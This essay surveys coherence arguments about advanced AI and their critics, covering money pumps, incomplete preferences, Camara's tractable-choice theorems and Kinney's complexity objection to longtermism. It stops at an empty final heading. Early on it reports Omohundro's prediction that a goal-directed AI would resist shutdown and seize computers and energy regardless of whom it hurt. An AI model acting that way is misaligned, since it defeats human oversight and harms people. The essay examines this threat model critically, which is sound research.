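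The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which predicts that AI systems that can improve themselves will converge on a design rooted in John von Neumann's work on economics. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he added that such systems would express their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change. He summarized the reasoning in a short conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

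The talk considers any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works. A powerful system can rewrite its own software. If it finds a faster algorithm, it benefits for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for faults and repair them.

Inconsistent preferences are one such fault. Suppose a system would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will travel in circles, using time and energy without improving its situation by its own standards. Other agents can also profit by offering it a series of bets that it will accept but that together guarantee it a loss. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem to show that only expected-utility maximizers are free of such weaknesses.

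Market competition and natural selection already push agents toward consistency, but only where some competitor is exploiting a weakness. A system that can inspect its own design can look for every weakness in advance. Omohundro expects it to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources" and, in the limit, to become a rational economic agent. He did not estimate how many resources this would take.

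The argument matters for AI safety because of what Omohundro thinks such agents would do. A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from switching it off. It would also try to acquire more computers and energy, because they would help it win, and it would have no built-in reason to care whom it hurt in the process.

### The circular taxi ride

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), an article on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI. His main example adapts Omohundro's. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will always pay $50 for a taxi to the city it prefers. Starting in Berkeley, it takes a taxi to San Francisco, another to San Jose, and a third back to Berkeley. It ends up where it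 started with $150 less, and may go around again.

Each ride looks reasonable on its own. To show that the three together are a mistake, Yudkowsky needs a standard that the agent itself accepts. Its preferences about cities conflict and cannot provide one, so he assumes that it consistently prefers more money to less. Staying in Berkeley would have left the agent in the same city with $150 more. The round trip is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one.

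Another example extends the argument to the independence axiom, using a version of the Allais problem. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 · u($5 million),

while the second requires 0.09 · u($5 million) > 0.1 · u($1 million), which is the same inequality reversed.

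Yudkowsky shows how this conflict can lose an agent money. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99, and a switch selects one of two gambles. Gamble A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and gamble B pays $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A. The agent prefers B, so it pays a cent to move the switch. Someone then rolls the tens die. If it shows anything but 9, the agent gets nothing under either gamble. If it shows 9, A offers a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent now prefers A and pays another cent to switch back. Either way, it ends up with less money than if it had left the switch at A.

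An agent that looks ahead can avoid this particular loss. It foresees that it would move the switch back after a 9, so the first cent would buy nothing, and it can keep its money. But it is then stuck with gamble A although it prefers B, and it would pay someone to lock the switch at B, because its earlier and later preferences still conflict.

### From visible waste to apparent coherence

Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows:

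1. Inconsistent preferences show up as dominated behavior, such as the circular taxi ride.
2. Strong and general optimization removes dominated behavior if a better alternative is easy to see and cheap to compute.
3. Once that behavior is gone, humans cannot predict any large inconsistency in the agent's choices in advance.

"Optimization" covers anything that makes an agent better at what it does, including engineering, training, natural selection and the agent's own changes to itself. None of these has to aim at making the agent rational. A programmer who sees an AI system spending money on circular taxi rides will correct the behavior, or the system may notice that it has lost $150 and try something else. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, which builds in an explicit objective. But the trained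 agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training.

The argument does not predict perfect coherence, which Yudkowsky thinks would take more computation than any bounded agent has. For example, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Suppose A is a mathematical statement that the agent has not yet proved, and B is a lemma that would help to prove it. Asked about A, the agent might give it a probability of 30%. Asked later about "A and B", it might notice that the lemma helps to prove A and answer 60%, even though it has learned nothing new about the outside world. To rule out such inconsistencies, it would have to consider every helpful lemma before answering any question.

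Yudkowsky sees two ways to defend a version of the conclusion. One is that advanced agents may obey some bounded standard of rationality, with rules for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. He finds this plausible, but the article doesn't specify the standard. Researchers have proposed several definitions of rationality relative to an agent's computing power.

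The other way is to limit the claim to inconsistencies that people can predict. If people can predict that an agent will make some inconsistent choice, the agent has enough computing power to predict it too, and to avoid it. An inconsistency large enough for people to care about should also harm the agent enough to be worth removing. Yudkowsky thinks that any practical conclusions should rest on this version. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restates it in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), saying that if humans could notice failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, so could the agent.

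This claim can hold even if an agent is often inconsistent, as long as no human can predict where the inconsistencies will occur. Someone watching a chess program much stronger than they are may know that it plays imperfectly, but they usually can't predict which of its moves will be mistakes, so their best forecast for any given move is that it will be good. Similarly, people might do best to reason about a superintelligent agent as if it were coherent, even if they are sure that it isn't.

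### Loopholes in the argument

Yudkowsky himself lists several ways the argument could fail. A training process might be strong enough to produce an advanced agent and still miss a particular form of inconsistency. The agent would also have to tolerate that inconsistency, since otherwise it would repair itself. Other inconsistencies might do the agent no harm, so fixing them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. Humans could predict these inconsistencies, but nobody could use them to make the agent worse off.

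Developers might also build a powerful system by running known algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, while preventing it from modifying itself or building other agents. Such a system could be very capable without going through the kind of optimization that removes inconsistencies.

Finally, there may be a better decision theory than expected utility, since people have not searched long enough to rule one out. But an observer could use this possibility to predict a specific inconsistency only if they knew the better theory and it recommended something like riding in circles. Given these uncertainties, Yudkowsky advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on its becoming coherent unless they have other safeguards.

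Ordinary features of AI development could open some of these loopholes. If computation is expensive, a developer may find it cheaper to tolerate some inconsistency than to remove it. Developers who cannot agree on consistent goals may prefer to leave a system's goals in conflict. As Adam Bales points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), current methods optimize a system in a training environment, so its choices may be consistent mainly in situations that resemble that environment.

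### Agents with incomplete preferences

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both appeal to theorems that they read as showing that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose objection Bales discusses, argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms about preferences with expected utility and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

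The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument requires. Under this theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that assigns positive probability to every possible circumstance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

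This agent may be vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with the egg and trades it for the album, because it does not prefer the egg. It then trades the album and a dollar for the egg, because it does not prefer keeping the album. It ends up with the egg and one dollar less.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley proposes the rule that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent that has traded the egg for the album would then keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg it gave up.

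If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule never requires it to act against a preference. The rule forbids any option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Because the preferences are transitive, anything worse than a forbidden option is also forbidden, so the agent never has to pass up a forbidden option for an allowed one that it likes less. It can also look ahead to avoid paths on which every option would be forbidden.

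A simpler rule is to trade only for something strictly better. This also blocks the money pump, but an agent following it would miss the chance to trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar.

Thornley's rule only requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so optimization would put little pressure on the agent to fill in its preferential gaps. This is an example of the harmless inconsistencies that Yudkowsky listed as a loophole. The rule also weakens the case for the other axioms, because the most careful money-pump arguments for them assume that preferences are complete.

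Bales is less persuaded. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behavior, but he does not work out the argument.

The taxi example also withstands Thornley's objection. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving from any situation to any other, and no sequence of trades can drain its money. Then it will not pay for every leg of a circular trip, because anyone could sell it that trip repeatedly. However, avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function, and even this result assumes that the agent can price every exchange.

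### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

Bales divides the argument into three claims: that others can exploit any agent violating one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AI system maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He rejects each claim as stated, but thinks weaker versions may hold.

Bales disputes the claim about the axioms by pointing to continuity. An agent that violates this axiom may refuse any gamble that carries some chance of a terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid that chance whether it is 10%, 0.01% or one in a trillion. This is not a certain loss, though it may look foolish, because the penny reduces the risk. Bales suggests that an AI system designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely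 bad. Formal models of agents without the continuity axiom exist, but they put fewer limits on what the agents might do.

He then asks whether immunity from exploitation would be worth the effort. A weakness that nobody exploits may do no harm. To exploit it, another agent would have to know the AI system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to make the right offers. An agent determined to profit could also use fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences protect against none of these.

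Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making a system consistent could instead have made it better at, say, finance, and consistency itself takes computation. Bales describes another drawback for an AI system that designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to change one of these, so that the successor prefers, say, A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's preferences. An inconsistent agent therefore does not always have a clear reason to make its successors consistent.

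Bales points to company boards as evidence that effective organizations can remain exploitable. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, yet majority voting gives the board cyclic preferences. Companies under strong competitive pressure still use majority votes, presumably because such cycles do little damage or voting has other advantages.

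Bales does not treat this evidence as decisive, and a self-improving AI system could inspect and rewrite its own decision procedure much more easily than a board can. Katja Grace notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made humans coherent. But people have built computers to do things that took humans evolution on that scale, so the human record is an uncertain guide to AI.

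Bales's weaker prediction is that optimization will push advanced AI toward behavior that resembles expected-utility maximization, most strongly in situations the system often meets and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. Since AI systems will operate among humans, they may become immune to the kinds of exploitation humans are capable of, an idea for which he cites Yudkowsky. The two largely agree on this point but differ more on how strong the pressure will be. The taxi passenger loses $150 without anyone setting out to exploit it. Bales accepts that such losses give an agent a reason to change, but only to fix the faults that ordinary events expose.

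### Whether the prediction has any content

Shah's main objection is that every behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, always opening the left-hand door in the tiger problem does so. An observer can define such a function even for a robot that only twitches, by assigning 1 to whatever twitch the robot makes after each possible history and 0 to everything else.

The same method can reconcile a money pump with consistent preferences. Bales describes an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its seemingly circular preferences are consistent if it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second, and an apple most at the third.

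If any behavior counts as maximizing expected utility, then we cannot predict what an AI system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility. For example, we cannot conclude that it will resist being switched off or try to acquire resources, since the twitching robot does neither.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who sides with Shah, looked for a restriction on utility functions that would give the claim content. The taxi passenger is inconsistent if utility can depend only on the present state of the world, but may simply like riding in circles if it can depend on the whole history. However, restricting utility to present states also excludes ordinary goals, such as an author's wish that at least one person read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world in the final year may not show whether that happened. Also, no one ever returns to exactly the same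 state. After the round trip, the passenger is older and remembers the ride, so calling the passenger inconsistent assumes that these differences don't matter.

Hidden states give the observer even more freedom, because the observer can also choose which initial beliefs to attribute to the agent. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has one step left and opens the left-hand door without listening. With the standard rewards, this is a bad choice if the agent considers both doors equally likely to be safe, but the best choice if it is more than 90% sure that the left-hand door is safe.

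Grace replies that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas a forecast concerns what is likely. The pressure toward coherence is informative if it makes twitching robots less common, even if it doesn't rule them out. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, which an observer cannot invent.

One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they cannot attend. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses, though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

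Grace expects such a program to settle on a consistent price for gym access, which would make it a more effective version of what it already was. It is much less likely to come to prefer that particular series of deals. She therefore thinks that pressure toward coherence is, on average, also pressure toward pursuing goals. She does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. The argument also may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond tendencies to behave in certain ways.

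A system might also resolve the worst conflicts among its preferences without adopting a single utility function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) suggests that intelligent systems have values that influence their decisions only in some contexts, as humans and other animals seem to. A commenter adds that agents may remove inconsistencies in the things they care about most and stop there, because becoming a maximizer in every respect would conflict with their existing preferences. The post presents its view as low-confidence speculation and calls for experiments on whether further training makes systems more coherent.

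Bales proposes to make the prediction informative again by restricting the utility functions, perhaps to relatively simple ones. Simple functions are easier to compute with, and capable agents may have a general bias toward simplicity. In the tiger problem over ten steps, for example, a function that assigns the highest utility to whatever the agent does may need 1,023 entries, one for each sequence of signals, while the actual rewards take only three numbers. If three numbers account for all the agent's choices, they will probably also help to predict what it would do in a slightly different problem.

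A utility function can be as simple as "always open the left-hand door" and still not yield Omohundro's predictions. To yield them, it must also concern outcomes in the world, over a wide area and a long time. Bales gives the example of a function that assigns one unit of utility to every chess game the agent wins, wherever and whenever it wins. An agent with that goal has a reason to survive and to gather resources.

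Reinforcement learning that rewards later outcomes may well produce goals about those outcomes, and it would penalize a policy that paid for a series of taxi rides that ended where it began. But this argument relies on facts about how developers train AI systems, and the coherence theorems add little support.

### What hardness results can test

The theorems on the difficulty of planning apply once someone has specified the states, probabilities and rewards. Whether they count against the prediction depends on whether it is about ideal choice, actual choice, or what observers can predict.

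Hardness results are irrelevant to a claim about what an agent with unlimited computation would choose.

Hardness results can contradict a claim about how real agents will choose only if the claim specifies which utility functions count and in which situations the agent has to do well. For example, an agent that always opens the left-hand door is coherent and needs almost no computation, but an agent that obtained the highest possible expected reward in every finite-horizon POMDP would have to solve PSPACE-hard problems.

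What human observers can predict about an agent depends on their computing power as well as the agent's. A planning problem that is too hard for a superintelligent agent is usually too hard for a person, who then cannot foresee the agent's mistakes. But it is sometimes easier to make a problem than to solve it. For example, a person can choose values for the variables of a logical formula first, and then write clauses that those values satisfy. The reduction from 3-SAT turns the formula into a POMDP whose best plan the person already knows, while a far more capable agent might fail to find it. The person could then predict that the agent will fall short, although it is debatable whether this would show incoherence or only ignorance.

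## The case that computational hardness undermines that prediction

Omohundro and Yudkowsky accept that perfect coherence might take too much computation, but they expect capable agents to come close to it. Work in economics gives reasons to doubt this. It suggests that an agent with many decisions to make can be both consistent and quick only if it ignores most of the connections between them, and that the agent may do much better by its own standards by choosing inconsistently.

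### Packing a bag

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue against Savage's theory, in which an agent ranks everything it could do and picks the top option. They argue that finding this option is intractable in most situations, for people and machines alike, which makes Savage's axioms implausible as a description of how anyone chooses.

The number of options is part of the problem. A shopper who may buy any selection from 10 goods has 1,024 selections to rank, and each further good doubles the number. A typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products. Still, a shopper with unlimited money could often just decide on each product separately. Choosing becomes hard when the goods compete for limited money or space. In the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, the aim is to fill a bag with the most valuable selection of items that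 stays within a weight limit. Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with ten items and a limit of 265:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

A natural shortcut is to take items in order of value per unit of weight, which is the order of the table. This selects the first five items, which weigh 223 and are worth 322. The remaining capacity is 42, one unit too little for item 9. The best selection is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh 265, the full capacity, and are worth 375.

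Someone who packed the first bag would presumably take the second if offered only those two, because comparing the totals of two bags is easy. No single ranking would then fit both choices, since the second bag was also available when they packed the first. The inconsistency arises because they can easily compare two options but can't easily find the best of many, not because they are confused about what they want.

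Bossaerts and colleagues reject a common defence of Savage's theory, that people need only choose as if they had done the calculation. They argue that if someone's choices always matched the best selection, whatever process produced those choices would have solved the problem, so the problem would not be intractable.

They also cite experiments. In one, participants had up to five minutes to pack a bag from 10 to 12 items, using a computer that added up the values and weights, and they earned more the closer they came to the best selection. The researchers graded each puzzle by how many items a solver must place correctly before the value-per-weight shortcut completes the best selection. (For the bag above, the number is three.) When the shortcut was enough, about 77% of participants found the best selection. When they had to place four items first, about 7% did, although they put more effort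 into the harder puzzles.

This grading depends on one particular algorithm, but a study of two other problems measured difficulty from each puzzle's structure alone and found the same decline. People do not reliably come close to the best answer either. *Approximation complexity and human decision-making*, from the University of Melbourne, reports that decision quality falls as a problem becomes harder to approximate. Bossaerts (2026) reviews two decades of such research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* and concludes that people facing hard problems neither follow rational decision theory nor simply avoid the uncertainty, as traditional accounts of ambiguity aversion predict. They also do not seem to decide in advance how much effort a problem deserves.

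A laptop can solve a 12-item puzzle instantly by checking all 4,096 selections, so these percentages don't show what an AI system can do. A similar decline could still appear in machines on much larger problems.

Savage's theory also requires coherent beliefs. Suppose each of the ten items comes with a security that pays $1 if the item belongs in the best selection. The items' values and weights determine which securities will pay, so an agent with unlimited computation would be certain about every one. Bossaerts and colleagues simulated a limited agent that filled bags at random and adjusted its beliefs after each attempt. After 30 attempts, the agent was still unsure which securities would pay. It would have done better by listing every full bag, since only 82 are possible.

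The knapsack problem shows that people fail to maximize the value of the bag, but coherence only requires that they maximize something. A shopper could stay consistent by choosing the bag worth 322 even when offered a direct choice between the two bags. This would be an odd preference, but it could be part of a coherent set. To show that hardness conflicts with coherence itself, one has to consider every utility function that the choices might fit and determine which of them a quick agent could maximize.

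### Camara's model of tractable choice

Economist Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) models an agent that makes n decisions at once, such as what to do about each of n investments. Each decision i has an outcome xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses among lotteries over that outcome. The lotteries may be correlated, as when two investments pay off in the same years. With two options for each of 100 decisions, 200 lotteries describe the whole menu, but the agent has 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations to choose from.

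Camara calls an agent's choices rational if there is a single continuous utility function u(x₁, …, xₙ) such that, from every menu, the agent chooses the combination with the highest expected u. This function can be as odd as the preference for the lighter bag. Allowing odd functions makes the negative results stronger.

The choices are tractable if some computer program produces them in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. The program must handle any choice between two complete combinations, as well as every "product menu", on which the agent can pick any option for each decision regardless of its other picks. Product menus have no budgets or weight limits, so they lack the feature that makes packing a bag hard. If choosing from them is hard, it is because the utility function connects the decisions.

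### Why consistent and quick agents decide each matter in isolation

Camara's first theorem covers agents that are indifferent when the outcomes of any two decisions change places. An investor who cares only about total income is an example. If P ≠ NP, such an agent's choices can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is additively separable:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

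If an agent's utility is additively separable across decisions, its expected utility is the sum of the expected utilities from each decision. The agent can therefore make each decision by looking only at the odds of the options in that decision, without considering its other decisions or how the lotteries are correlated. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing and have often observed it in experiments. For an investor who cares only about total income, additive separability means that each extra dollar is worth the same as the last. So either the investor is indifferent to risk, or maximizing expected utility is NP-hard.

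The proof uses MAX 2-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when each clause has two conditions. The proof is simplest for an agent whose utility equals its largest outcome, like someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Suppose the clauses are "x or y", "not x or y" and "x or not y", and a random draw selects one. The agent makes two decisions, one for x and one for y, each between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery. A lottery yields 1 if its value for the variable satisfies the selected clause, and 0 otherwise.

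The largest payoff is then 1 exactly when the selected clause holds, so the agent's expected utility equals the share of clauses that its choices satisfy. Choosing "true" for both variables satisfies all three clauses, for an expected utility of 1. Choosing "true" for x and "false" for y satisfies two, for an expected utility of 2/3. A fast way to maximize expected utility would therefore also be a fast way to solve MAX 2-SAT, which is NP-hard.

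Other utility functions need different payoffs. If utility is the square of total income, the lotteries above give 4 for a clause with two true conditions and only 1 for a clause with one, although both clauses hold. Camara corrects for this by dividing the draw for each clause into three equally likely cases, which stand for the three ways the clause can hold: both conditions are true, only the first is, or only the second is. A lottery pays γ in the first case and 1 in the other two, provided that its value for the variable agrees with the case. The total incomes in the three cases are then

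- 2γ, 1 and 1 if both conditions are true;
- γ, 2 and 0, in some order, if one is true;
- 0, 1 and 1 if neither is true.

The average squares are (4γ² + 2)/3, (γ² + 4)/3 and 2/3. Setting γ = √(2/3) makes the first two equal to 14/9, so all satisfied clauses are worth the same, and more than an unsatisfied one. Camara proves that an adjustment of this kind exists for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable, though for some of them the corresponding problem is to satisfy as few clauses as possible.

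### Decisions with a few connections

Without symmetry, an agent can take some connections into account and still choose quickly. Suppose someone has to decide which city to live in and whether to buy snow boots, a swimsuit and many other things. How useful each purchase is depends on the city but not on the other purchases. They can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. Camara calls methods like this dynamic choice bracketing.

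The Hadwiger number measures how connected the decisions are. Each decision is a point in a graph, and two points are linked unless the utility function splits into a part that ignores one decision and a part that ignores the other. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of mutually linked points that you can get by deleting points and merging linked ones. In the city example it is 2, however many purchases there are. For an investor who cares about the square root of total income, every pair of decisions is linked, so the number is n.

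According to Camara's second theorem, an agent without symmetric preferences can be rational and tractable only if the Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the number of decisions. Doubling n can then add only a fixed amount to the Hadwiger number. The theorem relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

A third theorem states the converse, that a quick method exists whenever the number stays this small, but the 2021 version of this claim seems too strong. If the decisions form a square grid and each is linked only to its neighbors, the Hadwiger number never exceeds 4. Yet choosing on such a grid can encode MAX 2-SAT for formulas whose diagram has no crossing lines, which is still NP-hard. Quick methods exist for small separate brackets and for branching patterns like the city example. So if anything, fewer consistent agents can choose quickly than the paper suggests.

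### An investor who does better by being inconsistent

The fourth theorem concerns an agent whose true objective no quick method can maximize exactly. The agent can still choose quickly and consistently, but only by acting on some simpler utility function. Camara shows that, for many objectives, such an agent cannot guarantee itself any fixed fraction of the best possible result, however small, whereas quick methods that violate the expected-utility axioms can guarantee half of it.

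A small example adapted from Camara's proof involves an investor who values total income at its square root. There are 98 companies and 100 equally likely scenarios. For each company, the investor buys one of two securities, "solo" or "boom". Company 1's solo security pays $1 only in scenario 1, company 2's only in scenario 2, and so on. Every company's boom security pays $1 in scenarios 99 and 100.

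An investor who considers each company in isolation prefers a 2% chance of a dollar to a 1% chance, so buys 98 boom securities. This portfolio pays $98 in two scenarios and nothing in the rest. By the investor's own standard, it is worth 0.02 × √98, or about 0.198. The best portfolio has one boom security and 97 solo ones. It pays $1 in 99 of the 100 scenarios and is worth 0.99, five times as much. With 9,998 companies and 10,000 scenarios, the portfolio chosen in isolation has 2% of the best portfolio's value, and this share falls further as the number of companies grows.

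A consistent agent that treats some decisions differently from others, and so may link some of them, does no better in the long run. If it can choose quickly, the links must be sparse, so a large group of decisions has no links among them. Camara builds the bad menu from that group and gives the agent no choice in the other decisions.

Now suppose the investor takes the companies one at a time and buys whichever security adds the most value to the portfolio so far, ignoring the companies still to come. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm. For the first company, the boom security is worth 0.02 and the solo security 0.01, so the investor buys the boom security. For the second, another boom security would raise the portfolio's value to 0.02 × √2, or 0.028, and a solo security would raise it to 0.03. The investor buys the solo security for this and every remaining company, and ends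 up with the best portfolio.

The greedy method doesn't always do this well. Suppose there are only two companies. The first offers a security that pays $1 in scenarios 1 to 51 and another that pays $1 in scenarios 51 to 100. The second offers one that pays $1 in scenarios 1 to 50 and another that is worthless. The greedy investor takes the first security from each company. The payments overlap almost completely, and the portfolio is worth about 0.72. Taking the other security from the first company would have paid $1 in every scenario, for a value of 1. Camara proves that the greedy method gets at least half of the best value if more income never hurts and extra income is worth less the more the investor already has.

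If someone offered this investor only the two complete portfolios, a short calculation would show that the second is better. The investor would then choose the portfolio they had passed over on the larger menu, so no utility function fits both choices. The investor could avoid this reversal by applying the greedy rule to pairs as well. But then even a tiny advantage in the first company would outweigh any loss in the second, which violates the continuity axiom. Bales used the same axiom to argue that an incoherent agent need not be open to exploitation.

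Camara's trilemma does not depend on this one method. For an agent that cares only about its largest outcome, a randomized method guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. Another method takes any quick, consistent rule, runs it and the greedy method on the same menu, and keeps whichever result is worth more by the true objective. This takes little extra time. On product menus it never does worse than the consistent rule, and on some it does much better.

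The coherence argument assumes that optimization removes dominated strategies. Here, an inconsistent strategy dominates the quick, consistent rule, so optimizing for results would push an agent away from coherence.

Pressure to remove dominated behavior would not lead the agent to a final rule, either. Camara points out that a program can always memorize the best choice for a few particular menus and otherwise behave as before. So any quick rule that ever makes a mistake is dominated by another quick rule that makes one fewer. If the true objective is intractable, every quick rule makes some mistakes, so an agent can keep removing dominated behavior forever.

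### Which of these results still stand

The first theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP. The trilemma rests on the stronger assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, even with "advice". Advice is extra information of polynomial length that may depend on the size of the problem but not on the problem itself. If such an algorithm existed, the polynomial hierarchy would partly collapse. An AI system's trained parameters could serve as advice, so the trilemma applies even to systems with unlimited training, as long as their size grows at most polynomially with the number of decisions they face.

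The second theorem assumes a non-uniform version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time even with advice. A subexponential algorithm that uses no advice refutes this version too, so the theorem lost its support when ETH was refuted in October 2026. Camara's 2023 summary of the work relies on the conjecture. Camara lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

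Much of the second theorem still holds under the trilemma's assumption. If the Hadwiger number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, such as √n, an agent that chose quickly and consistently could still solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time with advice. The theorem no longer covers Hadwiger numbers that grow faster than log n but slower than every fixed power of n. For example, if the number is d = (log n)², such an agent could solve MAX 2-SAT with d variables in time 2^O(√d). OpenAI's new algorithm for 3-SAT is far slower than that, so a weaker conjecture than ETH might restore most of the theorem.

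Camara's proof of the trilemma uses the logarithmic limit from the second theorem in one step, but a looser limit is enough. For example, if the Hadwiger number stays below n^0.01, the group of unlinked decisions still has roughly n^0.99 members, which is enough to build the bad menu. The trilemma therefore does not depend on ETH.

### The same argument against longtermism

Similar reasoning appears in the debate over longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Longtermists often compare actions by expected value. Kinney (2022), in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, argues that this approach may be unable to guide action because it requires probabilities that nobody can compute.

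Kinney represents a theory of the world as a belief network, a set of propositions that each have a probability depending on whether certain others are true. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given proposition in such a network has any chance of being true. To see why, let some of the propositions be coin tosses that set the variables of a logical formula, and let the last one be "the formula holds". This last proposition has a positive probability if and only if the formula has a solution. Kinney takes longtermists to believe that people should pay to make a sufficiently terrible event less likely if it is possible, however improbable, but should pay nothing to prevent an impossible one. To apply this principle in general, they would have to solve Cooper's problem.

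Longtermists could reply that they need to act only when an event's probability exceeds some threshold, because there are limits to how bad the event can be and how easy it is to prevent. Kinney answers that deciding whether it does is also NP-hard for any threshold below one half. But the hard cases are those in which the probability is close to the threshold, because random simulation can quickly estimate a probability to within a small margin and so settle the others. In the hard cases, a wrong decision makes the expected outcome only slightly worse, provided that the harm is bounded.

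Kinney's argument is stronger when the agent has to learn from evidence. The quick simulation works only for probabilities that are not conditional on any observation. If the agent has observed something improbable, almost none of the simulated worlds will match the observation, and no efficient method exists for networks in general. An efficient method does exist if every combination of propositions has some chance of being true, but its running time grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. If a margin of 0.05 takes one minute, a margin of 0.0001 takes about 174 days.

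Kinney accepts that climate models and the evidence on nuclear weapons justify concern about those risks. He is much more skeptical about catastrophes caused by AI, for which he sees no model supported by data. His skepticism rests more on the lack of data than on complexity theory. Cooper's theorem is about belief networks as a class and does not show that inference is hard in the network for any particular risk.

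Even perfect probabilities would leave the problem of control, because what an intervention is worth depends on how well people act afterward. Comparing two interventions is at least as hard as the threshold question, which asks whether the optimal value of a POMDP exceeds some number r. To show this, add a first step to the POMDP with two options:

1. Enter the POMDP on the next step. With a discount factor of γ, this is worth γV*, where V* is the optimal value of the POMDP.
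2. Move to a safe state that pays r(1 − γ) at every later step. These payments add up to γr.

The first option is better exactly when V* is greater than r. For example, with γ = 0.95 and r = 10, the safe state gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a value of 9.5. Madani and colleagues proved that the threshold question is undecidable over an infinite horizon, so no algorithm can determine for every pair of interventions whether the first is better.

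Under discounting, however, this undecidability affects only exact ties, as it does for the threshold question. A planner loses nothing by choosing either of two tied interventions, so its real difficulty is the amount of computation required.

The problem is more serious for the many longtermists who reject discounting the welfare of future people. In Madani and colleagues' stronger construction, an agent cares only about whether it ever reaches some goal, and no algorithm can always determine whether its best chance of success is above 99% or below 1%. If the agent could instead take a coin toss with a 50% chance of success, one option would be better by at least 49 percentage points, but no algorithm could always choose correctly.

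If the world will settle into a stable state by a known date, the horizon is finite and the comparison is decidable, though still PSPACE-hard in general. But if the date depends on what people do and could be arbitrarily late, there is no fixed horizon.

### What carries over to AI

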